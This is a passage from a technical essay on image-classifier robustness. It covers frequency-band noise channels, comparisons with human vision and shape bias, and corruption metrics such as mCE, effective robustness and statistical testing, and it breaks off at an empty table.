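The human figure of 1.0 octave is based on very little data. The fitted curve peaks at a height of exactly 4, halfway between the bands at 28 and 56 cycles, and has a height of 2 at each of those bands. So people apparently had a measurable threshold in only two of the seven bands, and no band was centred at the peak. Curves from 0.7 to 1.4 octaves wide would pass within about an eighth of a step of all seven points. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54. That is still narrower than any of the networks, but their summary that the networks are "2 to 4 times as wide" is more precise than the data allow.

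The fit also distorts the height of the peak. It implies that people are more sensitive than ResNet-50 at their worst frequency, although people tolerated more than twice as much noise as the model did in both middle bands.

Each network classified only about 31 images per combination of band and strength. At 50% accuracy, that gives a standard error of 9 percentage points, so a network with a true accuracy of 60% would score below 50% about one time in eight. The noise strengths also double at each step, so a threshold can take only five values. As a result, many networks have identical fits. ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and at least four others share the same three parameters to two decimal places.

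The published numbers are not fully consistent either. The main text lists the transformer ViT-B as the narrowest network, at 2.30 octaves, but the list of fits implies about 3.5. The widest network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 5.98 octaves, is also listed in an appendix as too inaccurate to test.

Low contrast is a further problem for adversarially trained networks. The three ResNet-50s with the strongest adversarial training scored below 50% on the grey, low-contrast images even without noise. Networks with slightly weaker training may have started only a little above 50%. If so, small losses in accuracy would push them below the threshold in many bands, and their channels would look wide even if noise affected them no more than it affected other networks. This might help explain why adversarial training widened the channel here but almost eliminated the accuracy drop under very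 fine noise in the later tests by Kihara and colleagues.

Subramanian and colleagues tried the alternative threshold, half of noise-free accuracy, on some of their networks and got very similar channels. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, used it for 48 differently trained ResNet-50s. They tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and all 1,000 classes in every condition. Without the adjusted threshold, the fit failed for more than half of the networks and gave a channel width of 11,295 octaves.

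With the adjustment, the widths were plausible, but a dozen networks still had exactly the same width, centre and height. Using more images therefore doesn't fix the coarse steps. A better test would use more noise strengths, spaced more closely, and narrower bands between 14 and 112 cycles. Gavrikov and Keuper also found no correlation between their results and those of the original 16-category procedure on the same networks, which casts doubt on using channel widths to rank models.

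The human channel, measured in cycles per image, changes with the visual angle of the image and with the eye's optics. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!*, a masking study of letters from 0.07 to 10 degrees of visual angle, found that the channel rises by about 26% in cycles per letter each time a letter doubles in size, or about fivefold over the full range. *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions* (Young and Smithson, 2014) showed that optical faults in the eye also shift the channel, by an amount that can't be predicted from the change in the letter's spectrum. The 14 people in the photograph experiment used their own computers, so the images probably covered different visual angles, but their individual centres were close together, at 39.1 cycles per image with a spread of 3.0.

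### Links with shape bias and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues also found that networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Shape bias is measured on images that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It is the share of answers that follow the shape, usually leaving out answers that match neither object. People score 0.96 or 0.99, depending on the study, while most of the 76 networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Channel width alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%.

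The correlation is substantial, but it's less clear what shape bias measures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the "texture" in these images includes colour and pieces of outline, and that it covers the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

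Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing away texture left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy and people with 98%. Cutting the image into a 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys local shape, left the network with 28% and people with 76%. On this test, the network's main weakness was its dependence on local shape rather than texture. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% after shuffling, and a CLIP transformer kept 76%, the same as people. The test used images that another ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the percentages may not apply to harder photographs.

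The other widely quoted result is that the three channel properties explained 66% of the variance in adversarial robustness among adversarially trained networks. This is weak evidence because the series contains only ten versions of ResNet-50, or seven without the three that failed the contrast check. Three unrelated predictors would explain about a third of the variance among ten networks by chance, and half among seven.

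Networks with wider channels were more robust, so the more robust networks were less like people. This pattern depended on the strength of the attack. The main analysis let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.1. With a more usual limit of 4/255 (about 0.016), channel width no longer correlated significantly with robustness in the adversarially trained networks. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the weaker attack was too easy to reveal differences between these networks. They also suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, but when Shao and colleagues trained networks to favour the human band in 2026, robustness to attacks did not improve.

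### Seeing a pattern is different from seeing through it

Contrast sensitivity also comes from thresholds, but for a different task, in which the observer reports whether a faint pattern is present. In a masking experiment, the observer has to recognise something else through noise that may be clearly visible. In the 2023 experiment, for example, people could recognise objects through the strongest low-frequency noise, although its contrast was far above the faintest they can see.

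Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured contrast sensitivity in multimodal language models by asking them yes/no questions. They showed each model band-filtered noise at 160 contrasts between 0 and 0.8, with questions such as "Is there a visible pattern on the image?" in 25 different wordings. For each frequency and wording, they fitted the share of "yes" answers with

$$P(c)=1-e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}$$

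where $c$ is the contrast, $\alpha$ sets the position of the curve and $\beta$ its steepness. The threshold is the contrast that gives 50% "yes", and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold.

The comparison with the human curve covers eight open models, all from 2025 or earlier. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's sensitivity rises and falls with frequency in the same way as people's, though not necessarily at the same level.

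| Model | Correlation with human curve |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.86 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.84 |
| Magma 8B | 0.76 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.69 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.54 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.31 |

The highest and lowest values came from two sizes of the same model, so neither size nor model family explains the differences. None of the models matched people in both the shape and the level of the curve. Qwen2.5-VL 3B had the most human-like shape but tied for the largest error in level. LLaVA-1.5 had the smallest error in level but only a moderate correlation.

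The answers also depended on how the question was worded. The two InternVL2.5 models were especially inconsistent, and LLaVA-1.5 was more stable. I doubt that poor vision explains all of this. The questions use different words ("pattern", "design", "motif" and "noise"), and a model that detects random blotches could sensibly answer yes to "noise" and no to the others.

Yes/no questions also make a model inclined to say "yes" look more sensitive than a cautious one that sees equally well. The fitted curve starts at zero, so it can't represent a model that says "yes" to a blank image. Experiments with people often avoid this problem by showing two images and asking which one contains the pattern.

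In *Do Computer Vision Foundation Models Learn the Low-level Characteristics of the Human Visual System?*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 45 image encoders a patterned image and a plain one and measured the angle between the two outputs, so the encoders didn't have to answer any questions. None of the encoders they examined in detail followed the human curve for faint patterns on a plain background. Agreement was better when the encoder had to register one pattern on top of another, which is closer to a masking experiment. However, Cai and colleagues chose the angle from several measures because it agreed best with human data, so the similarity may be somewhat overstated.

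They also modified the encoders to accept unrounded pixel values, because rounding to 256 levels often causes errors larger than the faintest contrast people can see. If the language models received ordinary 8-bit images, they may have been unable to match human sensitivity at the frequencies people see best.

Contrast sensitivity can still be informative about robustness, since band noise in photographs did the most harm at the frequencies where models detected patterns best. However, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues show this for only two models, InternVL3 2B and 8B, both of which have a clear peak in sensitivity, and only on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. By contrast, the human detection curve in this study peaks at 16 to 24 cycles per image, below the 28 to 56 cycles at which noise most disrupts people's object recognition, although differences in viewing conditions could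 account for some of the gap.

### Blurring the input makes models more human-like

A model can have human-like accuracy and still fail on different images. Error consistency measures whether two observers tend to get the same images right and wrong:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share one would expect by chance from their accuracies. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

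In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) raised error consistency without retraining the model. They blurred the test images before giving them to ViT-H-14, a large CLIP model, and compared its answers with those of people who had seen the unblurred images for 200 milliseconds. The comparison covers 17 sets of distorted or restyled images.

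| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, shrunk to 64×64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |

Shrinking the input images was enough to raise CLIP's error consistency above the 0.31 of Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted for classification. Imagen also shrinks its input, to 64×64 pixels, so the result undermines their earlier suggestion that Imagen made unusually human-like choices because it had learned to generate images.

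The improvement in raw agreement is small. If the averages in the table applied to one set of 100 images, CLIP and a person would both be right or both be wrong on about 73 of them before blurring and 75 after. $\kappa$ rises more than raw agreement because blurring also lowers the agreement expected by chance. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) found that many published differences between vision models on this measure are not statistically significant. Chance probably doesn't explain the improvement here, though, because blurring improved nearly all the models that Wolff and colleagues tested.

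Wolff and colleagues' result doesn't match the frequencies of the narrow human channel well, although they see the two as consistent. Their best blur has a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, it leaves about 15% of the amplitude at 28 cycles per image, 2% at 40 and almost nothing at 56, so it removes most of the band in which noise stops people from recognising objects.

Viewing time may explain the conflict. People are relatively more sensitive to low frequencies when an image is flashed briefly. The blur roughly matches human contrast sensitivity at a viewing time of 200 milliseconds, but people in the masking experiment had unlimited time. Apparent image size and the difference between adding noise and removing frequencies could also matter. An experiment that used the same images, size and viewing time for both tests could settle the question.

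### Are people the right standard?

People are by definition the standard for a model of human vision. In robustness testing, human performance is most useful as proof that a noisy image still contains enough information to identify the object. If people can name the object and a classifier can't, it is fair to expect the right label from the classifier, which has missed information it could have used. Every network in the 2023 experiment missed such information under band noise.

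Matching people is a less sensible target. On the benchmark that Wolff and colleagues used, the highest possible error consistency is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, error consistency must fall towards zero, because a model that makes no mistakes has none in common with people. Their blurred CLIP became more human-like partly because its accuracy fell by 6 percentage points.

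Models have also overtaken people on some corruptions. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusually severe distortions, found that some transformers beat people by a large margin on images covered with a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Some also beat people when stickers hid parts of the picture, probably by using the visible background. Comparing accuracy with people's doesn't show whether the background is a reliable clue, which makes using it helpful, or an unreliable one, which makes using it risky.

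The right human reference also depends on the task. Fourteen online volunteers are reasonable for telling bears from bicycles, but not for reading X-rays or classifying land from satellite images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images relied more on texture, and networks for medical images more on colour, than networks for everyday photographs. In those fields, the useful comparison is with trained specialists working under their normal viewing conditions, and a model may need to outperform them.

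## How should accuracy drops be compared across corruption families?

If a classifier loses 10 points of accuracy to fog and 20 to noise, the loss from noise is larger in points, as a percentage of clean accuracy and as a multiple of the clean error, because the clean accuracy is the same in both cases. No formula can correct for badly matched severities of fog and noise. The measures can give different rankings when a tester compares models with different clean accuracies or averages over many corruption families.

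### Two models, five measures

Let $A_0$ be a model's accuracy on clean images and $A_c$ its accuracy on corrupted ones. The error rates are $E_0=1-A_0$ and $E_c=1-A_c$. Let $g$ be the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% in a test with ten equally common classes. Model A's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%, and model B's falls from 80% to 58%.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better |
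| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under corruption | $A_c$ | 70% | 58% | A |
| Absolute drop | $A_0-A_c$ | 25 points | 22 points | B |
| Relative drop | $(A_0-A_c)/A_0$ | 26.3% | 27.5% | A |
| Error ratio | $E_c/E_0$ | 6.0 | 2.1 | B |
| Retained accuracy, corrected for chance | $(A_c-g)/(A_0-g)$ | 70.6% | 68.6% | A |

Model A is the better choice for corrupted images because it gets 12 more right in every hundred. The other four measures describe how much the corruption affected each model, which is useful for understanding a weakness but can be misleading for ranking models.

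The error ratio is the most sensitive to clean accuracy. If A's clean accuracy rose to 97.5% and its accuracy under corruption stayed at 70%, its error ratio would double to 12, even though the model had only improved. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, found an example in images of tissue samples. AlexNet's error rose from 14.9% on clean images to 26.9% on corrupted ones, a ratio of 1.80. MobileNetV2's error rose from 9.7% to 26.6%, a ratio of 2.75. MobileNetV2 was more accurate than AlexNet on both clean and corrupted images, but it had the worst ratio of the ten networks on that dataset.

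A model that ignores the image and guesses has an absolute drop of 0, a relative drop of 0 and an error ratio of 1, which would all normally indicate perfect robustness. The problem is visible only in the chance-corrected measure, which becomes 0/0. The correction matters most when there are few classes. For example, a two-class model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps 78% of its accuracy but only half of its advantage over guessing.

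### Mean corruption error

Benchmarks with many corruption families usually report the mean corruption error (mCE). For a model $f$, a baseline model $f_0$ and corruption family $c$ at severities $s$, Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption error as

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_s E_{s,c}(f_0)}$$

and the mCE is the average of $\mathrm{CE}_c$ over the families. The baseline itself always scores 1, or 100 if the researcher reports percentages, and lower is better. The division is meant to stop hard families from dominating the average.

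Normalizing by a baseline's error can also reverse a ranking. In the CIFAR-10-C results of Yin and colleagues, the adversarially trained network has a higher average accuracy than the ordinary network (81.0% versus 77.3%). But with the ordinary network as the baseline, its mCE is 1.08, which is worse than the baseline's 1.00. The table shows the drops in percentage points for five of the fifteen families.

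| Family | Error, ordinary | Error, adversarial | Ratio | Drop, ordinary | Drop, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 5.1% | 13.0% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Fog | 10.0% | 27.4% | 2.7 | 6.3 | 14.6 |
| Snow | 15.0% | 17.4% | 1.2 | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| Glass blur | 43.2% | 19.8% | 0.46 | 39.5 | 7.1 |
| Impulse noise | 45.7% | 31.2% | 0.68 | 42.0 | 18.4 |

Brightness and fog cause the reversal. Without them, the adversarially trained network's mCE would be 0.84. The ordinary network makes very few errors on these two families, so the mCE divides by a small number. One extra point of error on brightness raises the mCE as much as 8.5 extra points on glass blur.

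If the adversarially trained network is the baseline instead, the same error rates give the ordinary network an mCE of 1.20, so each network looks worse when the other is the baseline. This can happen with any arithmetic mean of ratios. A geometric mean (the fifteenth root of the product of the fifteen ratios) avoids the contradiction, because swapping the two networks inverts it. It is 0.93 for the adversarially trained network relative to the ordinary one, and 1.07 for the reverse.

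The reversal can occur only when the two models have different strengths. Yin and colleagues' AutoAugment network beat the other two on both measures, with 86.1% average accuracy and an mCE of 0.64.

With AlexNet, the standard baseline for ImageNet-C, a point of error on brightness counts only 1.6 times as much as a point on impulse noise (92.3% divided by 56.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. Such a baseline would make the mCE equal to the plain average error. Any baseline gives a usable score, but the choice of baseline can change how models rank, as the CIFAR-10-C results show.

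### Clean accuracy, floors and ceilings

The adversarially trained network's poor ratio on brightness comes almost entirely from its error on clean images, which was already 12.8%, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary network. The brightness corruption added only 0.2 points. Fog is a real weakness, since it raised this network's error by more than twice as many points as it raised the ordinary network's.

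Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE separates the two cases by subtracting each model's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_s\big(E_{s,c}(f)-E_0(f)\big)}{\sum_s\big(E_{s,c}(f_0)-E_0(f_0)\big)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of the relative CE over families. With the ordinary network as baseline, the adversarially trained network has a relative CE of 0.15 on brightness and 2.3 on fog, and a relative mCE of 0.44. On the same table of errors, this network is therefore slightly better than the ordinary one on average accuracy, slightly worse on mCE and far better on relative mCE.

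That last score makes the model look too robust, because a model with low clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose. The ImageNet results of Hendrycks and Dietterich show the same effect. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is much better than AlexNet's 100, but its relative mCE is 105.0. According to the baseline errors listed in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 61%. It raises ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 47%. ResNet-50 is far more accurate with and without compression, but it loses about 23 points and AlexNet about 17, so its relative CE on JPEG is about 1.3.

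The relative CE is also unstable when its denominator, the baseline's accuracy drop, is small. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network lost only 1.3 points to brightness, so small chance differences in that drop change the ratio a lot. If the baseline loses no accuracy, the ratio is undefined.

Because accuracy can't fall below zero, scores have less room to get worse on difficult families. AlexNet is already wrong on 92.3% of images with impulse noise, so no model can have a CE above 1.08 there, while on brightness the limit is 1.77. A terrible result on impulse noise therefore raises the mCE only slightly more than AlexNet's own result would.

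A corruption family that is too easy can't distinguish good models. *LAION-C* reports that the scores of recent models have levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. On the harder distortions in LAION-C, the accuracies of nine models had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks. LAION-C sets the highest of its five intensities so that either people or a standard vision transformer would perform at chance. This leaves room for better models to score higher, but it also means that an average over all five levels includes one at which many models are close to guessing.

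### Families that count several times

Averaging over families gives extra weight to any kind of corruption that appears under several names. Yin and colleagues tested their noise-trained ResNet-50 on 12 ImageNet-C families, and its average accuracy was 6.5 points higher than the ordinary network's. It gained about 25 points each on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. On the other nine families, it gained 0.3 points on average, with a gain of 10 points on glass blur and losses of 9 to 10 on contrast and fog. Counting the three kinds of noise as one family would reduce the overall gain from 6.5 points to 2.8.

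Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, devised a way to detect such duplicates. They train one network on images with corruption 1, an identical one on images with corruption 2, and a third on clean images only. For each network $m$ and corruption $c$, they compute retained accuracy without a chance correction, $R_c^m=A_c/A_0$. The overlap between the two corruptions is

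$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{\text{clean}}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{\text{clean}}}+\frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{\text{clean}}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{\text{clean}}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction compares how well training on corruption 1 protects against corruption 2 with how well training on corruption 2 does. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption protects equally well against both, and 0 means that training on one gives no protection against the other. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably. The pattern was similar for two network designs.

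Laugros and colleagues then split ImageNet-C into the eight families with the most overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. Four specially trained ResNet-50s improved on the ordinary one by 10 to 22 CE points in the first group and by 5 to 10 in the second. They attribute this difference to the benchmark's imbalance, which favors methods that work on noise and blur. That is plausible, but noise and blur may also be easier to train against.

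Removing duplicate corruptions from a benchmark doesn't add the types it lacks. Laugros and colleagues found two simple corruptions that did not overlap with any ImageNet-C family: a border of uniform colour around the image, and a uniform square at a random position. Three of the four special networks did worse than the ordinary one on both.

No set of weights for averaging accuracy drops across corruption families is neutral. Someone who knows how often each corruption occurs in practice can weight it accordingly. Otherwise, it's reasonable to average similar families first, then average the groups, and publish the separate results so that readers can apply their own weights. In a frequency sweep, the choice of bands also acts as a weighting. With ten narrow bands at high frequencies and two wide ones at low frequencies, a model's average mostly reflects its performance at high frequencies.

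### Effective robustness

Another approach compares each model with what one would expect from its clean accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* introduces it with two models, one of which falls from 80% to 75% on a harder test set and the other from 90% to 76%. The second model started 10 points ahead and finished only 1 point ahead. To judge whether that is unusual, one fits a curve to many ordinary models,

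$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where $x$ is clean accuracy, $w$ and $b$ come from the fit, and expit is the inverse of logit. The effective robustness of a model is its accuracy on the harder images minus the expected accuracy:

$$\rho=A_c-\beta(A_0)$$

The logit scale stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%, so a straight line on that scale never predicts an impossible accuracy.

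Whether model A or model B counts as more robust depends on the fitted curve. If ordinary models follow a curve with $w=1$ and $b=-1.5$, a model with 95% clean accuracy should score 81% under corruption, and one with 80% should score 47%. Model A then has an effective robustness of −11 points and model B has +11. With $w=0.34$ and $b=-0.14$, both models perform almost exactly as expected, so neither counts as more robust than the other.

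A positive $\rho$ doesn't make a training method worth using, because the method may have lowered accuracy on both test sets. The same paper therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness, which is the accuracy on the harder images with the method minus the accuracy without it. In a test on neighbouring video frames, for example, the effective robustness of adversarially trained models averaged +6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50s among them averaged −8.5.

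Effective robustness makes sense only if clean accuracy predicts accuracy on the harder images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with thousands of models. They measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains. (They used the probit scale, which is similar to the logit.)

| Test for CIFAR-10 models | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- |
| Fog | 0.99 |
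| Brightness | 0.94 |
| White Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Gaussian noise with the covariance of CIFAR-10 images | 0.93 |

White noise, the usual reference for band noise, is thus one of the corruptions for which effective robustness works worst. Models with the same clean accuracy differ widely in their accuracy under white noise, so a large $\rho$ is not unusual. The last row fits the theory of Miller and colleagues, in which a linear trend appears if the corruption scales the variation of the images equally in every direction. Band noise adds variation in only a few directions, so it probably has no reliable linear trend either. The trends were more linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, so the problem may be smaller on ImageNet-C.

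Later studies found more exceptions. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found a linear trend on only some tasks, though better clean performance was never systematically associated with worse performance on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found cases where it was. A tester should therefore plot the ordinary models before fitting a line, and leave out $\rho$ if the points don't lie close to a line.

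The choice of clean test can also bias comparisons between models with different training data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned web photographs from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when YFCC images were used instead. A model tends to score lower on a clean test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its expected accuracy $\beta$ and makes $\rho$ look better.

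Their remedy is to predict $A_c$ from two clean accuracies, one for each training set:

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

On one new version of the CIFAR-10 test set, this reduced the average effective robustness of 89 ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. It also shrank the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this explanation by changing the training data directly. On sketches and other artistic images, a CLIP model trained only on natural images performed much more like ordinary ImageNet models than a CLIP model trained on renditions such as drawings did.

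These studies used natural changes between datasets, not added noise, but the warning also applies to corruption tests. *LAION-C* shows that web-scale training data already contains images like those in ImageNet-C. If one model was trained on many blurred or noisy photographs and another was not, a difference in $\rho$ may reflect only that difference in training data.

### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen measure is uncertain, because the test images are a sample. If a model gets a share $A$ of $n$ independent images right, the standard error is

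$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 images and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points on either side. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. Intervals computed from the standard error are unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are computed directly from the binomial distribution, are safer there, and Miller and colleagues use them for every model in their plots.

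Two models should see the same images with the same noise. Suppose model X gets 500 of 1,000 noisy images right and model Y gets 470. If they saw different images, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be 2.2 points, and the result could easily be chance. If they saw the same images, the tester can count how often they disagreed:

| | Y right | Y wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X right | 440 | 60 |
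| X wrong | 30 | 470 |

The 910 images on which both were right or both were wrong provide no evidence about which model is better. Of the other 90, X won 60 and Y 30. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 450 tests. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the two counts of disagreement. Here it is 0.9 points, less than half of the unpaired value. This comparison is McNemar's test.

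Comparing two accuracy drops involves four answers per image, since each model sees a clean and a noisy version. The tester can score an answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and compute

$$d_i=(X_i^{\text{clean}}-X_i^{\text{noisy}})-(Y_i^{\text{clean}}-Y_i^{\text{noisy}})$$

for each image $i$. The average of $d_i$ is the difference between the drops, and its standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt n$.

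For an mCE or another ratio, a bootstrap is an easier way to get a confidence interval. One draws $n$ images at random with replacement, recalculates the whole score and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw has to keep all of an image's corrupted versions together. ImageNet-C has 75 corrupted copies of each photograph, and treating them as independent images would make the interval far too narrow.

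Drawing new noise for the same images helps less than one might expect. Suppose half of the images are easy and a model gets them right in 90% of noise draws, while the other half are hard and it succeeds in 10%. With $R$ draws for each of 1,000 images, the variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(0.16+\frac{0.09}{R}\right)$$

Differences between images contribute 0.16 to the variance, and the noise contributes 0.09. The standard error is 1.6 points with one noise draw per image and 1.3 with ten, which takes ten times the computation. Using ten times as many images with one draw each would reduce it to 0.5. Repeated draws are still useful for estimating how much of the variation comes from the noise, and they help more when the conclusion concerns only the images tested.

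Testing whether a training method works in general requires several trained networks, because two networks trained in the same way from different random starting points can respond differently to noise. Adding more images or noise draws doesn't measure this variation. Zhang and colleagues averaged their tissue-sample results over three training runs. Miller and colleagues examined a breast cancer dataset on which models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one.

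### Testing hundreds of frequencies

A 32×32 Fourier heat map has 514 distinct cells. If two models are equally accurate in every cell and the tester compares them in each one at the usual 5% significance level, about 26 cells will show a "significant" difference by chance.

The most extreme cell is especially misleading. Suppose a model's true error is 50% at every frequency and the tester uses a fresh set of 1,000 images for each cell. The worst cell will typically show an error of about 55%, and a reader could mistake it for the model's weakest frequency. Using the same images in every cell reduces chance differences between cells, because easy and hard images then affect all cells alike, but doesn't remove them. The tester can check the result by finding the worst cell with half of the images and measuring its error with the other half.

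The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 514 cells, a difference must then be about 3.9 standard errors to be significant, instead of 2.0. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which $p_k\le 0.05\,k/514$, and counts the first $k$ differences as significant. If the cells are independent or positively correlated, no more than about 5% of these differences should be false on average.

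Neighbouring cells do tend to rise and fall together, and a permutation test can take that into account when comparing two models:

1. For each image, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two models' answers to that image in every cell.
2. Recalculate the difference between the two heat maps and record the largest difference in any cell.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Accept a difference in the original maps only if it is larger than 95% of the recorded values.

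The number of tests includes any that the researcher ran but did not publish. Someone who tries ten sets of band limits and reports the most striking one has run ten sweeps. Choosing the bands and the main measure in advance avoids these extra tests. With the same images, a test of two or three bands will also detect smaller differences than a full heat map.

### What to report

Papers may use the same name for different measures. Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, report an "mCE" that uses only severities 2 and 5 and doesn't divide by AlexNet's errors. They warn that it is not directly comparable with other published values. Their printed formula subtracts one error from the other, while the text says to add them. AlexNet's score of 83.2% makes sense only if the two errors are averaged.

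"rCE" has at least two meanings. In *DFM-X* (2023) and *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), it is a relative corruption error, measured against a baseline model. Zhang and colleagues use it for a model's corrupted error divided by its own clean error. Papers that use the standard formula may still test on different images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers prepare ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and it specifies which AlexNet errors it used. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still reports mCE, but for corrupted versions of ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes, so its values don't belong in the same ranking as results on all 1,000 classes.

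Severity labels can be ambiguous even within one corruption family. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, and the levels don't match. The paper proposes publishing three measured values for every level. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of the average squared pixel change, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares a trained network's responses to the two images. For band noise, PSNR contains the same information as the norm. A norm of 8 on a 32×32 channel gives a PSNR of 12 decibels at any frequency, so SSIM and LPIPS are more likely to show differences between bands.

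A report on a band-noise test is easiest to compare with others if it includes:

- The exact model and its training data, including any noise or other corruptions used in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask for this too.
- The number of test images and classes, and the accuracy of guessing.
- The band limits in cycles per image, the shape of the mask, and whether the colour channels share the same noise.
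- The norm, with a statement of which pixels and channels it covers, and the share of energy still inside the band after clipping and resizing.
- Whether the model received the images directly from memory or from compressed files.
- Clean accuracy, and accuracy for every family or band at every strength. With these numbers, readers can calculate any measure in this section.
- The formula for each summary score, the weights, and the baseline's own errors.
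- The number of noise draws and training runs, the method behind the confidence intervals, and how many comparisons the researcher made.
- A file with each model's answer to every image. Without it, nobody else can make a paired comparison with a new model.

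## Does a model's frequency profile predict its accuracy under realistic corruptions?

A network that tolerates high-frequency noise usually does better on grainy images and on some kinds of blur. Its accuracy on foggy images is much harder to predict from its frequency profile, and there is little evidence from photographs taken in actual bad weather.

### How a corruption gets a frequency label

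The tester first has to find out at which frequencies a corruption acts. This means subtracting the clean image $x$ from the corrupted image $C(x)$, transforming the difference, and computing the share of its energy at high frequencies:

$$h(C)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|^2}{\|C(x)-x\|^2}\right]$$

Here $H$ is a high-pass filter. Yin and colleagues use one that keeps coefficients with at least three cycles both across and down the image. It keeps 729 of the 1,024 coefficients, so white noise scores about 0.71 rather than 1. They average the share over all test images and all five severities of CIFAR-10-C.

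The frequency label of additive noise doesn't depend on the image, but the label of a blur or contrast change does, because these corruptions only alter what the image already contains. The table shows three corruptions applied to the eight-pixel row with two bright dots and to a smoother row that has only the two-cycle wave (0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, repeated). "High" in the table means the four-cycle wave.

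| Corruption | First four pixels, dots | High share, dots | High share, smooth row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
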